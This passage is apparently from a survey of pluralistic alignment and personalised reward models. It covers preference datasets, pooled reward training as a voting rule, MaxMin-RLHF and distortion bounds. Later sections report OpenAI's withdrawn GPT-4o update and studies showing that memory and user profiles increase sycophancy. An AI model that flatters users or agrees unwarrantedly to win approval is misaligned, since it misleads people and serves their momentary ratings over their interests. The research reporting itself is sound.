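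They then tested whether LLMs could learn different values from such answers:

1. They took opening prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing.
2. They prepared three versions of the data. In one, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each answer independently. Another used PRISM's original answers from 21 LLMs. In the third, Llama wrote four answers together that were meant to differ.
3. For each prompt, GPT-4o picked the answer that best expressed a target value, such as tradition. It broke ties arbitrarily.
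4. They adapted two Llama models to these choices by four methods. One put ten examples in the prompt, another trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, and the other two added further training on preferences.
5. GPT-4o compared the adapted model's answers to the test prompts with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the model had not moved towards the target value.

The table shows win rates for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains an LLM on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

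| Target value | One LLM, independent answers | 21 LLMs, independent answers | One LLM, answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement from training as a rise in win rates from close to chance to around 70–90%. This is roughly right for three of the values, but training towards secular-rational values reached win rates of only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Some win rates with independent answers were also well above chance. Examples in the prompt worked less reliably than training. For survival values, the smaller model won 43% of the time with contrasting examples and 49% with examples from PRISM's original answers.

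The models probably learned little from independently generated answers because those answers often tied on the value being judged. If four answers are equally secular, GPT-4o's choice of the most traditional one is nearly random, and a model trained on many such choices learns mostly noise. Generating the answers with 21 LLMs helped somewhat for traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one LLM to vary its answers.

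In this experiment, GPT-4o rather than people chose the preferred answers, applying one fixed value at a time, and it also marked the results. Because the judge was the same, this is a fair test of whether the data contained enough contrast to learn the judge's preference, even where the judge was wrong about what counts as traditional. But it can't show how many people hold such preferences, or how well a model would learn them from a few noisy choices. The answers also differed on values because the researchers asked for that, so the same instruction may not help a model learn tastes in humour or detail.

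### The released dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of choices by real people in the same five countries. They told raters to follow their own opinions and gave them no rubric. At the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among one default answer and three answers written to differ from one another. At later turns, all four answers were written to differ.

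| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Community Alignment has more choices per rater, which makes it more useful for training personal models. Raters also explained 44% of their choices, and these explanations can help show whether two people picked the same answer for the same reason.

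Researchers can measure disagreement directly on the shared prompts, since at least ten people chose from the same answers to each one. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so the 2,582 prompts provide more than 116,000 pairs. With four answers, chance agreement is 25%, compared with 50% for two. If five raters choose one answer, three choose another, and one chooses each of the remaining two, 13 of the 45 pairs agree. That is 29%, barely above chance, although half the raters chose the same answer. Researchers would still have to ask some people the same question twice to find out how much of this disagreement is noise.

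The choice of shared prompts probably reduces disagreement. The researchers used an LLM to write them and told it to avoid subjects such as politics, health and human rights. All raters needed some English, and most were well educated, so the data may also miss some differences within each country.

Answers written to express different values can still be alike in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how far the chosen and rejected answers went along with what the user had said. Among US raters in Community Alignment, the two did so equally in 45% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the subject and on whether the user's claim was valid. When the two are equal, the rater's choice can't show whether they like being agreed with.

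More contrast also does not guarantee that a personal model will predict better. In the tests by Eldagla and colleagues described earlier, LoRe did worse than a ready-made reward model on new choices from Community Alignment.

### When contrast exaggerates disagreement

Asking people to choose between contrasting answers can also make them look more divided than they are in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues picked sets of survey answers that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible, so tastes should matter most in these choices. With four options, chance would give each answer 25%, but participants chose the default answer 35% of the time in India, 45% in Brazil, 51% in France, 53% in Italy and 61% in the US. Many people who disagree about which of the other answers is best may be content with the default.

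How much this matters depends on how often a difference in taste comes up. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular answer, 40% prefer a traditional one, and everyone chooses against their own taste 10% of the time. The earlier formula then gives 32 percentage points of room for personalisation on comparisons between such answers. If only one comparison in ten in ordinary use involves this difference in taste, and people agree on the rest, the overall room is about 3 points. A researcher who tested only contrasting answers would overestimate the overall room tenfold.

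*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, builds in contrast more strictly. It uses votes on Reddit comments to estimate what different communities prefer. Lin and Wei reject comments that are too similar and discard any set without a range of emotional tones and popularity levels. This is useful for testing whether an LLM can tell communities apart, but the amount of disagreement partly reflects how they selected the comments.

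Answers to general questions about values can exaggerate disagreement too. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns survey responses from 92 countries, many more than Community Alignment covers, into synthetic preferences between AI answers. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, people in all five countries made similar choices, and the two dimensions that separate countries well in the World Values Survey hardly separated them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the prompts were about everyday matters. A religious person, for example, may not want religion in an explanation of quantum mechanics.

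Personalisation helped only slightly in a test with ordinary conversations. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare four LLMs on prompts of their own. Participants preferred the first reply from an LLM tuned to their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for one tuned on everyone's ratings. The gap may be small because people's tastes differ little in ordinary use, or because both LLMs learned from PRISM, whose answers may have been too similar to show what its users wanted.

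How much the answers shown to raters should differ therefore depends on how the developer will use the reward model. If it will only choose among an LLM's usual answers, the developer should measure disagreement on those answers, because the system can't satisfy a preference that none of them meets. If the developer plans to train the LLM to write differently for different people, raters need to see answers that the LLM would not normally write. A separate sample of ordinary prompts and answers can then show how often the raters' disagreement matters.

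## What happens to the minority under one pooled reward

A pooled reward model gives each answer a single score, even when raters disagree. If there are only two answers, the one that most raters choose gets the higher score. With three or more, the majority's favourite can score lower than another answer, and which answer scores highest can depend on how often raters saw an answer that is nobody's favourite.

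### Pooled training as a voting rule

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to both B and C, but a pooled model trained on random pairs of these answers gives B the highest score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The average points are:

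- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the model fits the data as well as possible, its scores rank answers by their average win rates. At the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one, since otherwise moving that answer's score up or down would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so it also means a higher actual one.

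In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. To match these rates, the model has to score B about 0.31 higher than A, which implies that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% actually do. A pooled model can reproduce the true share for any one pair, but no set of three scores can reproduce all three shares in this example.

The minority does well in this case. B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of people put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Borda count can also reject an option that, like A, beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of dissatisfied majorities as well as erased minorities.

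Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which can change the voting rule unintentionally. The model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win, which is called the Copeland rule. A wins both of its pairs, so it ranks first and 40% of people get their last choice.

The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any answer. Halpern and colleagues extend it to answers that appear with unequal frequency. In the example, B outranks A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. If the LLM writes C 10% of the time, A gets the higher score. An LLM that produces many paraphrases of C can therefore change the winner even though nobody's preferences have changed.

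Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters put B last instead of second, B's score drops below 1.2 and A wins. Park and colleagues design a scheme that imposes costs on raters to make honesty their best strategy, but raters must give probabilities over several answers instead of simple choices.

### Strong preferences and hidden context

Comparisons record which answer people prefer but little about how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10. The average user gains 1.2 units,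 but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons.

The user's income is an example of hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts:

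P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A will win 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model was not given the standard used for each comparison. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing harm, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The table shows the results for a version of the method that assigns a probability to each reward on a fixed list.

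| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of rewards, scored by the average | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Range of rewards, scored by the bottom 1% | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that look bad by either standard. Predicting a range without scoring this way did not help. The same rule could protect a minority from answers it strongly dislikes. But the range doesn't show who dislikes an answer, and it can be wide because raters made mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with labels of hateful and offensive posts, where each post has three annotators and a 2–1 split may mean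 that one of them misread it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. It sets a minimum for how much worse an LLM trained on the pooled reward will serve a group than one trained for that group alone:

loss to the group ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. Shrinking the group from half the population to almost none of it only doubles this minimum, while changing ε can make it large or negligible. So the result matters little for a small group whose preferences are close to everyone else's.

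In their experiments, small groups fared much worse than large ones. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different instructions. The researchers trained a pooled reward model on mixtures of data from the two groups and tested it on equal amounts from each. The last column reweights their figures by each group's share of the training population.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the average user |
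|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

Average accuracy was 69% at both 1-to-1 and 10-to-1 ratios of majority to minority, but accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this drop. The pooled model did just as badly for the dissenting user in Personal-LLM.

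MaxMin-RLHF tries to serve both groups with one LLM:

1. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. It retrains each model on its assigned users, then repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
3. At each step of training the LLM, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the LLM to raise that group's reward.

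GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of the original LLM for three pairs of groups. On average, the LLM trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57% of the time by the minority's standard and 57% by the majority's. An LLM trained on a pooled reward, with a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, won 45% and 55%. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its reward models from evenly divided groups, so the pooled model at 1 to 1 is a fairer comparison. That model won 53% and 55%, which reduces the minority's gain from about 12 points to 4. With only 50 test prompts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

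Maximising the lowest reward also requires a way to compare rewards between groups. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change any of its predictions, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the original LLM's answers. These gains still aren't directly comparable, because people who answer more consistently get larger differences between their scores even if they care no more about the outcome. And if one small group is hard to please, training may keep optimising for that group even if this greatly lowers everybody else's rewards.

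### How far average welfare can fall

Even a developer who cares only about the average user can do badly with pooled comparisons. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion, which is the highest average utility an LLM could have achieved divided by the average utility it achieves after training. Utility is how much a person benefits from an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person prefers answer A to answer B with probability sigmoid(β × the difference in utility), so β here measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. At a β of 5, someone whose utility is 1 for A and 0 for B picks A 99% of the time.

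Suppose that 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other answer. At a β of 5, the minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority chooses against A only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, A wins 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The pooled data looks as if everyone were indifferent, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

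With many possible answers, no method can find A in this data except by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, every training method has, for some populations, a distortion of at least:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. Linking several answers from each person could help, because the people who love A would pick it every time it appeared.

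Pooled RLHF does worse than this minimum. If training can change the LLM freely, the worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. Training usually has to keep the LLM close to its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

The exponential case arises when raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, that the LLM hardly ever writes. The scores of A and B then depend on how often each beats C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may beat C slightly more often than A does, even though almost everyone prefers A to B. Training can't change the LLM enough to make it write C regularly, so it makes the LLM write B more often.

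The distortion grows only in proportion to β, rather than exponentially, if raters compare answers drawn from the LLM itself and developers cap the fitted scores. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) cites a 2026 proof of this by Oko and colleagues.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion by not using scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in an average head-to-head vote. But a good guarantee for average welfare doesn't protect every minority. In the example with three rankings, this method would always give answer A, which 40% of people rank last.

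### When a group model is enough

An LLM that knows something about its users can give different groups different answers. Brodkey and colleagues train one system on overlapping groups, so a young expert, for example, influences and benefits from the answers for both young people and experts. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person. One group included everybody, and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

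For the worst-served group, distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.08 with group-specific choices, 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Training on everybody's choices raised average welfare but left several subgroups worse off than a random choice would have. The researchers chose the groups partly for their unusual preferences, so arbitrary groups would probably gain less from group-specific choices.

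How well a group model works depends on how much the members agree. Brodkey and colleagues define disagreement within a group as the difference between two averages: the utility members would get if each received their own favourite, and the utility they would get from the best single answer for the group. Call the minimum distortion from the previous formula k. With unlimited data and no limit on how far the LLM may change, they prove that:

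group's average utility ≥ utility from the best single answer − (k − 1) × disagreement

Suppose each person in a group gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from any other, and 90% share the same favourite. The best single answer gives an average reward of 0.9, and the disagreement is 0.1. At a β of 5, the group is guaranteed at least 0.75. If the group splits evenly between two favourites, the disagreement rises to 0.5 and the guarantee is no longer useful.

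A low distortion can also hide such a split. Distortion compares the LLM with the best single answer for the group, and in the evenly split group that answer pleases only half the members. An LLM that always gave it would have a perfect distortion of 1 but disappoint the other half every time. Repeating some questions can help reveal such splits, as it does for a whole population.

Demographic groups often predict tastes poorly. In the Community Alignment survey, people in all five countries made similar choices, so a separate model for each country would have missed most of the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids predefined groups. It trains a set of reward models so that if 40% of raters prefer A to B, about 40% of the models score A above B. This preserves minority views, but a developer still needs information about a user to choose a model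 for them.

### Choices that bind other people

Personal reward models avoid the conflict between majority and minority when each user can receive a different answer. One user's preference for short replies doesn't affect anyone else, but how a driverless car drives also affects pedestrians and other drivers. If every car followed its owner's reward model, a pedestrian's safety would depend on the preferences of the approaching car's owner. Even a perfect model of those preferences would contain no information about what the pedestrian would accept.

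Models of individual people can still inform a joint decision like this. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats with raters from its dataset, predicts how each would judge a new case, repeats this with other raters who fit the seats, and reports a typical verdict. For the car, a developer could reserve seats for pedestrians if pedestrians were among the raters.

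Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies the idea to LLMs:

1. Developers learn shared reward functions and fit personal weights for each person, as in LoRe.
2. The LLM writes several different answers to a prompt.
3. The reward model of each person on the jury ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks one answer for everybody.
4. As values change, developers fit weights for new people and add them to the jury.

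Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries who gave different weights to six moral values, such as equality and respect for authority. The fitted models matched the simulated person's ordering of two answers 86% to 91% of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on only one of the three questions.

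On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury picked the 16th-century jury's answer more often than any other under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular answer. It usually picked the 20th-century jury's answer under Borda count and the Copeland rule. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the 20th-century jurors, which probably concentrated their first-choice votes. The voting rule therefore partly determines whose values prevail. Pooled training sets the rule by default, whereas Freedman's system lets people see and debate it.

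A visible vote doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. A minority with 40% of the seats can still lose every vote, although it can at least show that it lost. The jurors are also only predictions of real people. Shrinkage pulls the models of unusual people towards the average, so a simulated jury may look more united than the people it represents. Real jurors can also change their minds after hearing one another. Freedman's experiment used hand-built simulated people and three questions, so it demonstrates the procedure but gives little evidence of how well it would represent real people.

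### The case for a shared standard

With a pooled model, everybody can inspect and contest the same standard. If it scores an answer wrongly, a critic can publish the example, and a correction helps all users. With a million personal models, each user sees only their own, and a harmful pattern could go unnoticed for a long time. The pooled model's advantage depends on developers disclosing whose answers they pooled and how they settled conflicts. The choice of raters also matters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), LLMs trained on demographically representative panels of PRISM participants ranked above one trained on the full pool.

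A public standard can leave users worse off when AI companies have interests of their own. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market where companies want to influence their users' decisions. If the companies' interests differ in the right way and they can personalise, competition gives each user results about as good as they would get from an honest company using only information that all the companies share. If each company must offer one model to everybody, they may all reveal nothing useful, because a company may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. The argument depends on users being able to tell which company's model serves them best, which is hard to judge for medical or financial advice.

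Pooling is easiest to defend when people disagree about facts or safety. Suppose 30% of raters prefer an answer that overstates what a vitamin can cure. A personal model would learn to give these users the false claim, and it would predict their choices more accurately as a result. A shared standard avoids this, but majority vote is a poor way to set one, since the minority may be the raters who know the subject. Developers need to check such answers against evidence instead.

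It isn't always clear whether a disagreement is about facts or values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* finds that training on majority labels made classifiers overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, and suggests that reward models may have the same problem. Two raters can agree on what a post means but differ on how much offence a website should tolerate, and a single label would record the majority's tolerance as if it were a fact about the post.

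## Whether users prefer personalised answers: tests with people and ChatGPT's default

A personal reward model can predict a user's choices better than a pooled one without making the user happier with the answers. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to show people personalised and generic answers and ask which they prefer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) did this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* and found that raters judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. However, the LLMs had personalised the answers for people other than the raters.

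### Judging for someone else

The users were 47 people from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Three raters, hired through the online platform Prolific, judged each stage of personalisation:

1. An LLM read a user's old conversations and listed lasting facts and preferences, such as "prefers bullet points". The raters judged whether each item made sense.
2. The raters, and five LLMs separately, decided which items should affect the answer to a new prompt.
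3. The five LLMs answered the prompt twice, once without the items and once using those that most raters had called relevant. For each item, the raters scored their preference from 1 (strongly for the generic answer) to 5 (strongly for the personalised one).

Problems appeared at every stage. The raters doubted or rejected more of the items from real conversations than from simulated ones. Over half of the doubtful items were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. At the second stage, each rater considered about 20% of the items relevant, while the LLMs selected 40% to 60%. One small LLM treated a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

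At the third stage, "no better" includes ties. The average score was 3.18, so the raters very slightly preferred the personalised answers overall. LLM judges gave higher average scores, between 3.4 and 4.0. Several of them favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, but these mentions made almost no difference to the human ratings.

The raters' scores correlated at only 0.33 with each other. If that holds for every pair, a perfect model of what the raters have in common would correlate at roughly 0.77 with the average of three raters' scores, because averaging removes some of the noise. Reward models trained to predict human scores reached about 0.3, which is close to the correlation between two raters but far below 0.77. They may have fallen short because they were small and had only a few hundred rated cases to learn from.

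Even a perfect model of these scores would only predict what three strangers think suits somebody else. A stranger can see that a steak recipe is wrong for a vegetarian, but can't tell whether a programmer is tired of programming analogies. The new prompts also came from a separate dataset, so the users had never asked these questions. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that users should ideally judge the answers themselves.

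Keeping only the cases where outside raters agree doesn't solve this. For *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), nine people chose the answer that best suited an invented person, and the researchers discarded pairs with low agreement. The remaining cases show what strangers expect such a person to want, which may be a stereotype.

Still, outside raters are probably not the main reason for the weak results. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *PRISM-X* judged answers to their own questions and also showed little or no preference for the personalised ones.

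### A benchmark built from users' own criteria

Researchers can also start from what users said they needed. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with its author's earlier posts and a list of points that matter to that person. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google LLM, wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

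| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, range across general reward models | 49–76% |
| None, Gemini 3 Flash | 72–76% |
| The user's list of points, Gemini 3 Flash | 98–99% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. But the models in the first two rows received no information about the user, so their results mostly show how well a general standard can match individual preferences. It can do better than chance because many people want the same things. One user's list, for example, included communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible answer might cover anyway.

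The answers also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, although the paper says the two differ only in how well they suit the user. A pooled model could therefore get some pairs right by recognising the better answer. The 98–99% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the same LLM had written the answers from the same lists.

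In practice, a chatbot would have to infer the list from the user's earlier posts. Adding the raw posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first convert the posts into a predicted list recovered the lost accuracy, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were with no information about the user. This fits the WildChat results, where much of the difficulty was in deciding which facts about a user mattered.

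A good benchmark should also predict which reward models will produce better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a small LLM, and then to train that LLM. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14.

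These correlations are weak evidence. With only six models, a random ordering would do at least as well about a third of the time for selection and a quarter of the time for training. The benchmark identified the best model, but the model it ranked last came second in both tests.

A benchmark of this kind can test whether a reward model uses personal information when the right choice depends on it. Like the contrasting answers in the Community Alignment survey, it can't measure how often the right choice depends on personal information in everyday use. An LLM wrote every rejected answer to miss what the user wanted. An ordinary answer would probably cover some of it, and the user could ask for the rest in a second message.

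### The GPT-4o update

All these tests assume that the answer people prefer is the better one for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users liked in a trial, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

OpenAI trains its LLMs with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update to GPT-4o, one of the LLMs behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when agreement isn't warranted. The other changes included better use of memory and more recent data, so the buttons were probably not the only cause.

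OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable and changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

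In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT, including a choice of default personalities.

### Two faults with different remedies

OpenAI's account describes two faults: rewarding what people approve of immediately, even if it serves them badly, and giving everybody the same behaviour when they want different things. Personalisation can correct the second fault, but a personal model trained on the same thumbs-up data would still have the first.

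Suppose honest criticism of a business plan is worth 2 to its author and praise is worth 1, but the pleasure of being praised adds 1.5 to the author's immediate rating. The author then rates praise 2.5 and criticism 2. A personal model that learns these ratings perfectly will choose praise, and more ratings will only make it more confident in that choice.

Personalisation can make this fault worse. Suppose that half of users overrate praise by 1.5, as this author does, while the other half find it irritating and underrate it by 1.5. The average rating for praise is then 1, so a pooled model chooses honest criticism for everyone. Personal models still give criticism to the users who dislike praise, but they flatter the half who overrate it.

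Correcting the first fault requires measuring success differently, such as by asking users again after they have acted on the advice or by checking answers against facts. OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Later ratings would probably be much scarcer than instant ones, so a developer might have to pool them across users even to learn what serves people well on average.

How strongly people's immediate choices favour answers that agree with them depends on who is choosing and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used an LLM to grade how much the answers in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user's claims.

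| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 36% | 25% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28% | 20% |
| Community Alignment | 16% | 14% |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Overall, users weakly preferred agreement, and much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

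Chatbot Arena's voters choose between replies to their own messages, much as ChatGPT's users do when they press a feedback button. This may explain why the voters rewarded unwarranted agreement more, although the two datasets also contain different kinds of conversation. So a developer who finds that paid raters have little preference for flattery can't assume the same of users who give feedback in the product.

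### Does knowing the user increase flattery?

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments found that memory increased sycophancy in most of the models tested, though the size of the increase varied greatly.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US college students used a chatbot for two weeks and each sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five LLMs ten descriptions of personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the person who wrote each post to be in the wrong. Each LLM answered with no information about a student, with that student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile that an LLM had written from those conversations. The table shows how often the answers did not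 suggest any wrongdoing, and the change in percentage points.

| LLM | No information | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than the personal details. Long conversations unrelated to the student also increased agreement for two of the LLMs, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so some of the effect comes from having a long conversation, whatever its content.

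*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates these causes more clearly, though its users are invented. It tested 14 LLMs on 3,298 messages, each designed to get the model to agree with a particular person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics reduced such agreement slightly. The matching profile had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the message.

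All 14 LLMs became more agreeable with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Together with the result for GPT-5.1, this suggests that memory does not have to lead to flattery and that developers can train models to resist it.

The form of the personal information also affects how sycophantic the answers are. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* compared user profiles with passages retrieved from earlier conversations. Profiles lowered the score for resisting sycophancy by about 2.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.6 for retrieved passages. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 95% of the answers they tested switched to the opposite position.

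That score measures how far an answer moves towards the user's preferences compared with a generic answer, so it may also penalise adaptation that the user would find helpful. Asking the LLMs to consider first whether the personal information was necessary helped only partly. It raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 20% to 48%, but the model scored nearly 100% when it had no information about the user.

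Personalisation can make an LLM more or less accepting of a user's view, depending on whether it is giving advice or debating. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine LLMs descriptions of invented users and had another LLM compare the answers with generic ones. When users asked for advice, the personalised answers were usually warmer, but they were more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In debates, they were more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

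The researchers matched descriptions to questions at random, so some of the challenges to users' views may have come from odd combinations. Even so, the results show that warmth and agreement can vary separately. A developer who measured only warmth would have missed that the LLMs also questioned users' assumptions more.

In longer exchanges, one LLM repeatedly challenged another that had to defend a position or a user's long-term goal. The defender gave in significantly more often when the challenger argued from supposed personal experience, but not when the challenger was merely described. If a user wants to get fit but would rather skip today's exercise, a persuasive personal story could therefore lead a chatbot to favour the immediate preference over the goal.

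### Letting users state what they want

Tone settings let users state a preference directly, so the system doesn't have to infer it from their reactions. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT users could already write custom instructions, and the company introduced preset personalities that August. A user who wants short, blunt answers can ask for them on the first day, without making dozens of comparisons. The user can also see and change the setting, which is much harder with a reward model's weights.

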